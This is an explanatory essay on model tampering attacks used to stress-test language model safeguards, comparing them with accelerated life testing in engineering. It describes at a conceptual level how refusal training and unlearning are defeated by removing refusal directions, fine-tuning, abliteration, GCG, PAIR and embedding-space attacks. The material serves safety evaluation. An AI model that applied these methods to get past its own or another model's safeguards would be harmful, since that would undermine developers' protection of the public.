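# Attacks on a Language Model's Internals as Stress Tests for Worst-Case Misuse

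## What internal attacks are and why testers use them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and then trains it further to act as an assistant that refuses dangerous requests. Before release, the developer or an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute usually checks how well that second stage worked by trying to get the model to do something dangerous, such as write malware or explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Most of these tests change only the text given to the model. Internal attacks change the model itself, by altering its parameters or the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers often call them model tampering attacks.

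Most real attackers cannot mount an internal attack, because they reach the model through a chat window. Testers use internal attacks anyway, following an engineering principle that if a product survives harsher treatment than customers will give it, it should also survive ordinary use. Whether this principle holds for language models is an open question. It matters because developers have to decide whether to release a model before real attackers have tried to attack it.

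### The worst output found is only a floor

Text reaches a model as tokens, pieces roughly the length of a short word. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible strings of twenty tokens. The usual estimate for the atoms in the observable universe is around 10^80. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, start from this mismatch. Nobody can try every prompt, so testers try some. If h(x) is the harmfulness of the model's output on prompt x, then

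largest h(x) among the prompts tried ≤ largest h(x) among all possible prompts.

Testers can compute the left side but want to know the right side, and they can't tell from the left side how much larger the right side is.

In a 2024 talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper gave the example of OpenAI's report that its models o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. Casper accepted the finding but pointed out that it was a minimum, because someone else might get more help out of the models than OpenAI's testers did. This kind of error always underestimates harm. The problem had also affected Casper's own work. That summer, Casper and co-authors had released models with a new defence and good test scores, and in less than a month researchers at Scale AI, a data company, were getting harmful answers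 from them with fairly simple multi-turn conversations.

Testers can miss harmful answers even to prompts they have already tried, because a model picks its words partly at random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, without using any tricks. With one answer per request, a second language model acting as judge counted no successes. With 100 answers each, it counted 25 of the 50 requests as successes, though some of the answers were incoherent or off the point. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism also designed its large pilot to ask 27 models each question only once, with no follow-up. About a third of the answers gave real help towards terrorist activity, and *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), the article on the pilot, presents every figure as a lower bound.

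### Where an attacker can intervene

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B, a widely studied model). Each layer updates the vectors it receives from the layer below, and these intermediate results are called activations. The model uses the final activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, samples one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how each layer calculates its results, and Llama-3-8B has about eight billion of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user, while activations differ with every input.

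An **input-space attack** changes only the text or image given to the model. A person may write the prompt, or an algorithm may search for it. Che and colleagues used five such attacks, including PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a string of apparent nonsense to the request. GCG builds this string by calculating how swapping each token would shift the output. The search requires the model's weights, but GCG still counts as an input-space attack because it produces text that anyone could paste into a chat window.

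An **embedding-space attack** sets a model's input vectors directly instead of choosing tokens from its vocabulary. Tokens correspond to scattered points in the vector space, but the attacker can choose any point between them. This makes the search far easier because a computer can improve a vector in small steps, whereas a search over text has to jump from word to word. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found in *Soft Prompt Threats* that these attacks trigger harmful behaviour more efficiently than text attacks or fine-tuning.

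A **latent-space attack** alters activations at one or more layers while the model runs. Some versions search for a small disturbance that produces the harmful answer. Others, known as steering, add a fixed vector whose effect the attacker already knows. The best-known case comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which compared a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests and took the difference as a "refusal direction". Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing when the component along this direction was removed from the activations at every layer. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and some refusal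 mechanisms that survive when an attacker removes one of those directions.

A **weight-space attack** changes a model's parameters, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on a small set of examples. The examples may be harmful, but ordinary encyclopedia text can also weaken safety training. An attacker can also edit the weights to permanently remove a refusal direction, which hobbyists call abliteration. The Tech Against Terrorism pilot included two models with their safety training removed, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Across the whole sample, 57 percent of answers were full refusals.

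Who can do which of these depends on access.

| Attacker | Prompts | Embedding- and latent-space attacks | Fine-tuning | Developer's filters and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | yes | no | no | in force |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | yes | no | yes, on data the provider can inspect | in force |
| Holder of open or stolen weights | yes | yes | yes, without restriction | absent, or easy to switch off |

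The fine-tuning access in the middle row has mattered a good deal. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, or bypass its safeguards. At least one large provider is now restricting this access. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* notice, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers cannot start new training jobs.

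The bottom row is growing. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reported that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that nobody can recall such a model once it is released. When users found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter them to a harmful degree, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

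### Two safeguards: refusal and unlearning

In refusal training, developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. The model learns to decline these requests, but most of the knowledge it would need to answer them remains.

Unlearning goes after the knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, give the rationale: a user who jailbreaks an unlearned model gains little, because the model no longer has the dangerous information. Their method trains the model on two aims at once. A "forget" term pushes its activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice in the subject, and a "retain" term penalises any change in its activations on ordinary text. The quantity to minimise is

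total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss,

where α sets how much the developer cares about keeping everything else intact. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, where guessing would earn 25. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge slipped only from 58.5 to 57.0, although the model also lost much of its ordinary virology.

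Li and colleagues tested whether unlearning had removed knowledge from a model or only stopped the model from showing it. They ran GCG against an unlearned model, Yi-34B, with one biology request and one cybersecurity request. GCG succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Simple classifiers trained to predict the right answers from the activations also did only slightly better than chance. These results suggested that the knowledge had been removed. But when they fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on cybersecurity text, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. Schwinn and colleagues likewise recovered supposedly deleted information with embedding-space attacks.

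Two prompts are a limited test, and fine-tuning on cybersecurity text may have retaught the model some things. Still, the episode shows why testers use internal attacks, since a tester who had stopped at GCG would have reported that the safeguard worked. Internal attacks also tend to need little computation. In Che and colleagues' experiments, they needed less than the leading input-space attacks.

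### Two yardsticks

Those biology scores come from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Experts wrote them to test knowledge close to the dangerous kind, and left out the most sensitive material. Li and colleagues withheld 122 questions as too hazardous to publish. Their models scored about the same on these as on the public set, before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a fair proxy for the more hazardous ones. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP-Bio to compare unlearning methods.

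If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the test's four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, Zephyr's fall from 65.5 to 29.3 percent means that k dropped from about 54 percent to about 6 percent. A model that scores near chance probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that a model can help, because it may have memorised facts it cannot combine into a plan.

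WMDP-Bio also barely tests refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions with and without the four answer options. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of the open questions, but when given options it almost always picked a letter, and it was right about as often on the questions it had refused in open form as on the rest. The choice of letter formed within a few middle layers, and activations were about three times closer to the refusal direction for the open version than for the multiple-choice one. The evidence from their second model, Qwen3-8B, was weaker. These results suggest that WMDP-Bio is suitable for testing unlearning, but that testers need a different test for refusal training.

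That instrument is usually StrongREJECT. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built it because researchers kept announcing attacks that hardly worked. One paper had claimed a 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 from simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden requests and an automatic judge, itself a language model, which decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5 and convert to a scale from 0 to 1. Then

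score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer with a 4 for specificity and a 3 for persuasiveness gets (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or 0.625. A refusal gets zero, and so does an answer that rates the minimum on both counts.

An attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds or its score on a harmful task, means little without the name of the judge, because the choice of judge can affect the result more than anything else. Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching the answers for stock phrases of refusal overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 and tended to rank attacks in the opposite order from the humans. Another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, was off by 0.01 on average. Two years later, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap for attacks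 that translate the request into languages such as Zulu and Guarani. These succeeded 96.0 percent of the time by phrase-matching and 2.7 percent by StrongREJECT's criteria. Many of the "successes" were just the request translated back into English. Nguyen and colleagues used a different judging model from the original StrongREJECT, so the earlier accuracy check does not cover their figures.

StrongREJECT uses requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so it measures whether a model complies but provides little evidence of whether the model could help with hard tasks.

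Internal attacks can also make test scores misleading, because an optimiser with access to the activations could force out the correct letter on a particular multiple-choice question even if the model didn't know the answer. Che and colleagues guarded against this by building each attack to work across all prompts at once, so that a higher score would reflect knowledge the model already had.

### The case for attacking a closed model from the inside

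In 2024 Casper proposed that testers use internal attacks even on models that the public will use only as a black box, by sending prompts and reading answers. Evidence suggests that safety training seldom erases what a model learned earlier, so a harmful capability stays in the network, where a successful attack can bring it out. A tester who can alter activations or weights should find it sooner than one who has to search for the right prompt. If even a tester with this access fails, a user who can only write prompts should find it much harder. Casper compared this to construction, where engineers design a building to hold several times its intended load and call that multiple the factor of safety.

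Casper hypothesized that a successful internal attack probably exploits circuitry that was already in the model, and that some rare prompt might activate the same circuitry. By April 2025, after a first large comparison of internal attacks with prompts, Casper made a stronger claim. In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper argued that resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a closed model's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.

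The building analogy is imperfect, though. Extra weight on a floor is more of what the floor already bears, whereas fine-tuning produces a different model, which may do things that no prompt could have made the original do.

How much that matters depends on what the test is for, and discussions of internal attacks often blur two purposes. The first is direct measurement. If attackers will hold the weights or can buy fine-tuning, they can do exactly what the tester did, so the test measures a real threat directly. The only worry is that the result is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, since a determined attacker may fine-tune for longer or on better data. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering attacks, even though both are open-weight families.

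The second purpose is indirect estimation. The developer keeps the weights private, so attackers can only send prompts, and the tester fine-tunes the model to estimate what prompts nobody has yet thought of could achieve. Suppose such a model scores 30 percent on WMDP-Bio, 35 percent with the testers' best prompts, and 60 percent after fine-tuning. If the weights were public, 60 percent would be the actual risk or a lower bound on it. For a closed model, the testers know that the best possible prompt would score at least 35 percent. They would like to conclude that it would score no more than 60 percent, which would make 60 a conservative estimate, meaning one at least as high as the true value.

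The measurement alone doesn't justify that step. If fine-tuning had reached only 40 percent while some undiscovered prompt could reach 55, the developer would release the model believing it was safer than it was. If no prompt could ever get past 36 percent, a developer who assumed prompts could also reach 60 might hold back a model that was safe to serve.

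## How engineers test products under excess stress

Manufacturers have a similar problem. They need to know how a product will hold up in ordinary service, but they often have time to test it only under harsher conditions. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a company building a communications satellite, which may have eight months to test parts that have to work for 10 or 15 years. Engineers raise the stress because almost nothing would fail at normal stress before the test ended.

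One of their data sets shows how little a test at normal operating temperature can reveal. An electronic device normally ran at 10 °C, and its makers wanted to know whether it would meet its target failure rate over 10,000 and 30,000 hours. They ran 30 units at 10 °C and none failed, so all the failures they could learn from came from units run at higher temperatures: 10 of 100 at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, and 14 of 15 at 80 °C.

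The makers needed a model of how heat affects lifetime to estimate, from the overheated units, how long a unit would last at 10 °C. Engineers have worked on such models for decades, and their rules for when to trust one are a good starting point for judging similar extrapolations with language models.

### The acceleration factor

The simplest way to speed up a test is to use the product more often. A bearing in one washing machine has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. If testers run 16 loads a day, 14 times the normal rate, the median life falls to about ten months. This works if the bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace. The method fails when a product needs time to recover between uses. A toaster that never cools down may fail from built-up heat, so the manufacturer would learn little about how long toasters last in kitchens.

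Many products don't sit idle, so testers raise the temperature, voltage, humidity or pressure instead. The standard model treats extra stress as a faster clock. If T(use) is how long a unit lasts under use conditions, meaning the stresses it meets in service, and T(x) is how long it lasts at stress x, then

T(x) = T(use) / AF(x).

AF is the acceleration factor, or how many times faster a unit fails in the test than in service. It equals 1 under use conditions. With a factor of 20, a unit that would last 20,000 hours in service lasts 1,000 hours in the test.

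In this model, known as the scale-accelerated failure-time model, the same factor applies to every unit, weak or strong. A weak unit that would fail after 2,000 hours in service fails after 100 in the test, and a strong one that would last 60,000 hours fails after 3,000. So the chance of failing by time t in the test equals the chance of failing by time AF × t in service:

Pr[T(x) ≤ t] = Pr[T(use) ≤ AF(x) × t].

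If 5 percent of units fail in the first 100 hours of the test, then 5 percent of customers' units should fail in the first 2,000 hours.

When engineers repeatedly load metal samples until they crack, lifetimes typically vary less at high stress than at low stress. A model that assumes the same spread at every stress level will then underestimate how much lifetimes vary in normal use, where stress is lower, and so fail to predict some of the earliest failures. Escobar and Meeker let the spread change with stress when they modeled one such data set, for a superalloy, even though the statistical evidence for a changing spread was not strong. They did so because assuming a constant spread could make the predicted life at low stress too long.

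### How temperature gives the factor

Many products fail because of a slow chemical reaction, such as corrosion or the breakdown of an adhesive, and heat speeds up chemical reactions. In the late 1800s Svante Arrhenius found a formula for how much:

rate = γ × exp(−Ea / (k × T)).

T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), γ is a constant that depends on the material, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1/11,605 electronvolts per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, roughly the minimum energy needed for the reaction to happen. The higher the activation energy, the more the reaction speeds up with heat. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate at the use temperature cancels γ and leaves the acceleration factor:

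AF = exp[(Ea/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

Suppose a chip runs at 55 °C (328.15 K) in service and engineers test it at 125 °C (398.15 K). The difference between the reciprocals of the kelvin temperatures is about 0.000536, and multiplying by 11,605 gives 6.22. If the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts (eV), the exponent is 0.7 × 6.22, or 4.35, and the acceleration factor is about 78. A thousand hours in the oven would then equal 78,000 hours of service, or almost nine years. If the activation energy is 0.4 eV, the factor is about 12, and the same thousand hours equal about 16 months.

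Both answers come from the same test, but one wrong parameter shifts the prediction more than sixfold. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference*, a software company's manual, warns that assuming an activation energy fixes the acceleration factor regardless of the test data. Engineers can instead estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures. The Arrhenius formula predicts a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of life against 1/T, and the slope of that line gives the activation energy. Even experienced engineers may know the value only within a range. For a glued power component that runs at 50 °C, past experience suggested 0.4 to 0.6 eV, which gives an acceleration factor between 13 and 46 for a test at 120 °C.

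Strictly speaking, the formula describes a one-step reaction. Most products degrade in several steps, and the formula works well only if one slow step determines the overall rate. Escobar and Meeker call this a strong assumption that engineers can rarely verify completely. If two reactions with different activation energies contribute to the damage, heat speeds up one more than the other, and no single acceleration factor describes the product.

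For voltage and pressure, engineers usually calculate the acceleration factor (AF) with a power law, AF = (test stress / use stress)^b. One manufacturer tested insulation for generators that would face 120 volts per millimetre in service. It tested 15 samples at each of five levels from 170 to 220 volts per millimetre. After 6,480 hours, all 15 samples at the highest level had failed and all 15 at the lowest had survived. The best estimate of b was 9, which gives a factor of 23 at 170 volts per millimetre. If b were 7, the factor would be 11, and if b were 11, it would be 46. The power law has less theory behind it than the Arrhenius formula, and engineers use it mostly because it has often fitted their data.

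### Tests that only look for weaknesses

The tests described so far are quantitative, meaning that engineers use them to predict how long a product will last. In a qualitative test, engineers break the product to find out what fails. The best-known kind is highly accelerated life testing (HALT). Engineers shake a prototype, heat and cool it rapidly, and increase the stress until something fails. Then they look for the cause, fix it if they can, and continue until something else fails. Reliability engineers also call qualitative tests elephant tests or torture tests.

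Despite its name, highly accelerated life testing (HALT) doesn't measure how long a product will last. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on American defence systems, it is "not even a form of accelerated life testing", because engineers use it to cause failures that are unlikely in normal operation. No established model converts an hour of violent shaking into years of service. The product also changes after the test, because the purpose is to redesign whatever broke. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list predicting life from HALT as a common pitfall.

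HALT can still be very useful because it can expose a bad solder joint in an afternoon, before the factory has made thousands of them. But engineers then have to work out whether each failure could also happen at normal stress. They can't tell from how quickly the prototype broke, so they usually need to understand the physical cause.

### Safety factors

The safety factor in Casper's building analogy is a margin on load that engineers can choose without running a test. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson contrast such margins with probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how likely different failures are.

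A product's failure rate depends on how much loads and strengths vary, as well as on its safety factor. Suppose loads average 10 tonnes and beams can hold 20 tonnes on average, for a safety factor of 2, and both vary according to independent bell curves. If the standard deviation is 1 tonne for the loads and 2 tonnes for the beams, the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 tonnes. The average margin of 10 tonnes is about 4.5 times that, so roughly one beam in 260,000 will fail. If the standard deviations are 3 and 4 tonnes, the combined figure is 5 tonnes, the margin is only twice that, and about one beam in 44 will fail. The second design has the same safety factor but is almost 6,000 times as likely to fail.

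Engineers keep using safety factors partly because they often can't do this calculation. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, distinguish variability, such as differences between beams, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Engineers can measure how much beams vary, but they can't easily measure the chance that their formula is wrong or that a future owner will fill the building with something nobody anticipated. Hansson (2006) writes in *Safe Design* that designers also have to deal with hazards that nobody can give a meaningful probability.

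Toxicologists similarly may divide a dose that did laboratory animals no harm by 100 to set a limit for people. Both the 100 and the safety factor for a beam are judgements about how cautious to be. Unused strength costs money, and Hansson points out in *Safety Factors* that somebody has to decide how to balance that cost against the danger of having too little in reserve.

### When engineers can trust the prediction

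The most important condition for a quantitative test is that the product fails in the same way in the test as it does in service. Engineers call the way something fails its failure mode. A battery can leak, short-circuit or slowly lose capacity, and heat may affect each of these differently. According to the standards organisation ASTM, the final estimate depends crucially on the assumption that the same mechanism determines life at both stress levels.

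This requirement is easier to meet with a component than with a whole product. A hot room will age a refrigerator's motor, seals, electronics and tubing at different rates. The National Research Council recommends accelerated tests mainly where one failure mode dominates and depends on one kind of stress. To check this, engineers can take failed units apart and compare them with units that customers have returned. They can also check whether lifetimes vary by the same proportion at each stress level, as the standard model requires. If the proportion changes, the standard model is wrong, and a new failure mode may be the cause.

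Engineers also need a good reason to believe their formula for how stress affects a product's life. The best reason is an understanding of the physics or chemistry, and the next best is long experience with similar products. A close fit to the test data isn't enough, because curves that fit equally well at high stress can give very different lifetimes at low stress, where there are few or no failures to show which curve is right. Escobar and Meeker cite a 1977 editorial by the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who argued that being "the only game in town" doesn't justify an accelerated test.

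Even a good formula is risky to extrapolate far beyond the data. *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a test of a new type of integrated circuit. Engineers wanted to know its lifetime at 100 °C. They ran 50 devices at each of five temperatures from 150 to 300 °C, and saw failures only at 250 and 300. On the 1/T scale of the Arrhenius formula, 100 °C is about 4.6 times as far from 250 as 250 is from 300. If the engineers drew a line through only the two temperatures with failures, and the measured life at 300 °C was too short by a factor of 1.2, the predicted life at 100 °C would be too long by a factor of 1.2^4.6, or about 2.3. The devices that survived at lower temperatures would help limit this error, but only by showing that life there was longer than the test.

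Evans wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of 10 were reasonable, but that much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". Practising engineers often exceed this rough limit. Escobar and Meeker quote the warning, yet many of their own examples have factors above 10. The factor is 23 for the generator insulation and 491 for a failure in the metal layers of an electronic device, with an activation energy of 1.2 eV.

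It does have a sound basis, though, because a milder test is much less sensitive to what the engineer doesn't know. If the chip that runs at 55 °C has an activation energy of 0.7 eV but an engineer thinks it is 0.8, a test at 125 °C will make the predicted life 86 percent too long. At 85 °C, where the true acceleration factor is only about 8, the same mistake makes it about 35 percent too long. But the milder test takes almost ten times as long, which is why people keep using large factors.

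Since some uncertainty always remains, Escobar and Meeker recommend sensitivity analysis, which means varying the doubtful assumptions to see how much the answer changes. In their example, engineers had tested metal springs at large compressions and wanted to know how long they would last at a much smaller one. The engineers were unsure whether the logarithm of life depended on the compression distance itself or on the logarithm of that distance. The model predicted that 10 percent of springs would fail by 900 million cycles if it used the logarithm of distance, but by 84 million cycles if it used the distance itself.

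The data favoured the first version without ruling out the second. From experience with similar materials, the engineers thought the truth was close to the first version and almost certainly less pessimistic than the second. They could therefore be conservative by designing for the second version's lower figure. This figure was conservative because the engineers had considered a range of plausible models and had grounds for thinking the one they used was more pessimistic than the truth, not because the test was harsh.

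### Failures that happen only in the test

Too much stress can cause failures that would never occur in normal use. Meeker's slides describe a test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) under six combinations of temperature and current, with 50 diodes in each. The engineers wanted to predict how long the diodes would last at 20 °C and 20 milliamps, and they counted a diode as failed when its light fell to 60 percent of its starting level. At the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps, a new failure mode appeared. When the engineers included the data from that setting, they got physically impossible estimates of life at normal stress. They had to leave that group out to get a sensible estimate.

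Engineers sometimes waste work fixing a failure that only high stress can cause. Escobar and Meeker mention a case from the statistician Wayne Nelson in which a company spent heavily to remove one. The fix may have made the product tougher, but it didn't help users.

When engineers extrapolate from test results, extra failures can push the estimate in the unsafe direction. In another test, engineers applied five voltage levels to a plastic insulation, from about 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre, to predict its life at 50. At the highest level, the insulation failed much sooner than the trend at the other four levels suggested, probably because heat had built up inside it. Meeker warns that failures of this kind, if unrecognised, make the conclusion too optimistic.

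A failure that occurs only under excess stress can make engineers overestimate how long a product will last in ordinary use. Suppose that insulation lasts 1,000 minutes at 100 kilovolts per millimetre, and that each doubling of the voltage divides its life by 16. It should then last 62.5 minutes at 200 and 16,000 minutes in ordinary use at 50. Now suppose that at 200 it also overheats and fails after only 15.6 minutes. An engineer who misses the overheating will conclude that doubling the voltage divides life by 64, and so will predict 64,000 minutes at 50, which is four times too long.

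### Failures that the test hides

High stress can also hide a failure that matters in ordinary use, because something else breaks first. Engineers call this a masked failure mode. It can happen even when every formula is correct and every failure in the test could also occur in ordinary use.

Suppose the chip from earlier has two failure modes. Mode A has an activation energy of 0.7 eV and causes failure after 100 hours at 125 °C. Mode B has an activation energy of 0.2 eV and would cause failure after 300 hours at that temperature. In the test, A destroys every chip long before B can appear. The engineers examine the chips, correctly identify A, look up its activation energy, and multiply 100 hours by 78 to predict a life of about 7,800 hours at 55 °C.

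But B depends much less on heat. Its acceleration factor between 55 and 125 °C is only about 3.5, so it causes failure after about 1,040 hours in service. The predicted life is about 7.5 times too long.

| Temperature | Mode A strikes after | Mode B strikes after | What the engineers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 °C | 100 hours | 300 hours | A |
| 97 °C | about 470 hours | about 470 hours | A and B together |
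| 85 °C | about 980 hours | about 575 hours | B |
| 55 °C (service) | about 7,800 hours | about 1,040 hours | B |

Chips fail from A first above about 97 °C and from B first below it. Testing more chips at 125 °C would not have revealed B, because in this simplified example they would all have failed from A. A second test at 85 °C would have revealed B after 575 hours. The engineers could also have found B by fixing A and repeating the original test, in which the chips would then have failed from B after 300 hours.

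Real units vary, so a few might fail from B even at 125 °C. Engineers can learn from these if they record the cause of each failure, not just its time, and analyse the modes separately. When estimating B, they can then count a chip that failed from A after 90 hours as one that had survived B for 90 hours.

Meeker's slides include two products that did well in accelerated tests and then had to be replaced at great expense. In 1972 AT&T introduced a new design of lead-acid battery, which accelerated testing suggested would last 70 years. The company installed hundreds of thousands of them during the 1970s, but problems began in 1978 and a large proportion had to be replaced. General Electric tested a new refrigerator compressor in the 1980s and stopped its accelerated tests after a year without failures. The first compressor failed in service after a year and a half, and nearly all of them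 would eventually have failed early. Replacing them cost more than $450 million. Masking may not explain either case, and Meeker notes that reliability disasters commonly involve several mistakes, but both companies relied on tests that had not revealed the problem their customers would have.

In the example of the chip, the engineers went wrong when they multiplied by 78. If they had claimed only that the chip would last at least 100 hours at 55 °C, they would have been right, even without knowing that B existed. With two failure modes, the life in the test is whichever is smaller:

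T(test) = min(T_A(use)/AF_A, T_B(use)/AF_B).

If neither factor is below 1, the life measured in the test can't be longer than the life in service. The engineers don't need to know the size of the factors or which failure mode occurs first. Testers hope to get this kind of bound from attacks on a model's internals. For a chip manufacturer, the bound is often too weak to be useful, because few customers would buy a chip guaranteed to last four days.

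The bound also holds only if the extra stress doesn't make the product last longer, which it sometimes does. Escobar and Meeker report that certain parts in copying machines survive more cycles when the machine prints faster. Humidity usually makes products fail sooner, but some products fail by drying out, and these would last longer in a damp test chamber than in a customer's home.

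## When an internal attack can bound what prompts achieve

The chip maker's minimum guarantee carries over to a language model if attackers with access to its internals never do worse than attackers who can only write prompts. For one kind of internal attack, simple mathematics shows that this holds for the best possible attack, but the best attack testers find may be weaker.

### Every prompt is also a sequence of embeddings

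An embedding-space attack on n positions can use any n vectors, including the exact ones that some prompt of n tokens would have produced. The model will then calculate what it would have calculated for that prompt. If h is the harmfulness of the answer, then

largest h over all prompts of n tokens ≤ largest h over all sequences of n vectors.

An attacker who can choose a model's input embeddings has every option a prompt writer has, and many more. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), a paper on adapting models to new tasks, used this containment argument to rank three methods. Choosing tokens is the weakest, choosing embeddings is stronger, and choosing the activations of some added positions at every layer is the strongest, because each method can do whatever the one before it can.

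By the same logic, some latent-space attacks also bound what prompts can do, but only if they control the activations at every layer for the prompt's positions. An attack on a single layer doesn't guarantee a bound, because the model also uses the prompt's activations at the other layers when it writes its answer, and the attacker doesn't directly control those.

Attackers can also choose from a smaller set of inputs that still contains every prompt. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) lets each position hold a mixture of tokens, such as 70 percent of one token and 30 percent of another. An ordinary prompt is a mixture with 100 percent of one token at every position. The best mixture does at least as well as the best prompt and no better than the best unrestricted embedding attack, so it gives a tighter bound.

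The inequality holds only if both attackers have the same number of positions, the same surrounding text, the same judge and the same number of tries. The number of tries is easy to overlook. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that had been made to unlearn what it knew about Harry Potter. Embedding-space attacks tailored to each of 55 questions recovered at most 25.5 percent of the answers. Asking the same model each question 100 times, with more randomness and no attack, recovered 27.8 percent.

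### The best attack and the one testers found

Suppose a model takes a single token as input and has a vocabulary of only three tokens, whose embeddings are the numbers 0, 1 and 3. An embedding attacker can use any number as the input, including the three available to a prompt writer.

| Input | Is it a token? | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0.10 |
| 1 | yes | 0.60 |
| 1.8 | no | 0.95 |
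| 2.3 | no | 0.30 |
| 2.6 | no | 0.55 |
| 3 | yes | 0.20 |

The best prompt scores 0.60 and the best internal attack scores 0.95. The difference of 0.35 is the access gain, or what the best attacker gains from being able to reach inside the model. Now suppose that the testers' search starts at 3 and moves in small steps for as long as the score improves. It stops at 2.6, where the score is 0.55 and a small step in either direction makes it worse. The attack they found is 0.40 below the best possible one, and this difference is the search shortfall. Then

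attack found − best prompt = access gain − search shortfall

0.55 − 0.60 = 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05.

The test underestimates what a prompt can achieve by 0.05, even though the containment argument is correct. An internal attack gives a conservative estimate only if the search shortfall is no larger than the access gain.

Testers can't detect this error, because they don't know the best prompt's score either. Suppose they tried only the tokens at 0 and 3 and reached a score of 0.20. Their internal attack would seem to lead by a comfortable 0.35. The lead they observe is the true margin plus whatever their prompt search missed, so a poor search makes an internal attack look more conservative than it is.

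*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), an ETH Zürich thesis, gives a clear example of a search shortfall on a harmless task. Akar tried to make small models answer English questions in German by appending either 20 text tokens or 20 freely chosen vectors to each question. He searched separately for tokens and vectors that would reproduce the activations caused by an "answer in German" steering vector at two strengths. The results are the percentage of 30 questions that the model answered in German.

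| Model | Strength of the steering vector | Text | Free vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 53.3 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 96.7 | 70.0 |

The free vectors did better in three of the four comparisons, but in the last they worked on only 21 of 30 questions, while text worked on 29. Vectors identical to the text's would have scored 96.7 percent, so the search fell short by at least 26.7 percentage points. Many of the model's answers were empty, which Akar attributes to a target so strong that it pushed the activations to extreme values. The optimiser worked well, since the free vectors generally matched their target activations more closely than text could, but a closer match didn't always produce more German.

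Schwinn and colleagues' Harry Potter test shows a similar shortfall. With five attack vectors, attacks tailored to each question recovered 21.8 percent of the answers, while a single attack shared by all the questions recovered 30.9 percent. A tailored attack could always have reused the shared vectors, so the tailored search missed at least nine percentage points. Schwinn and colleagues think the tailored attacks overfitted. The attacks were optimised to make the model begin with an agreeable phrase, which it can do without giving the right answer.

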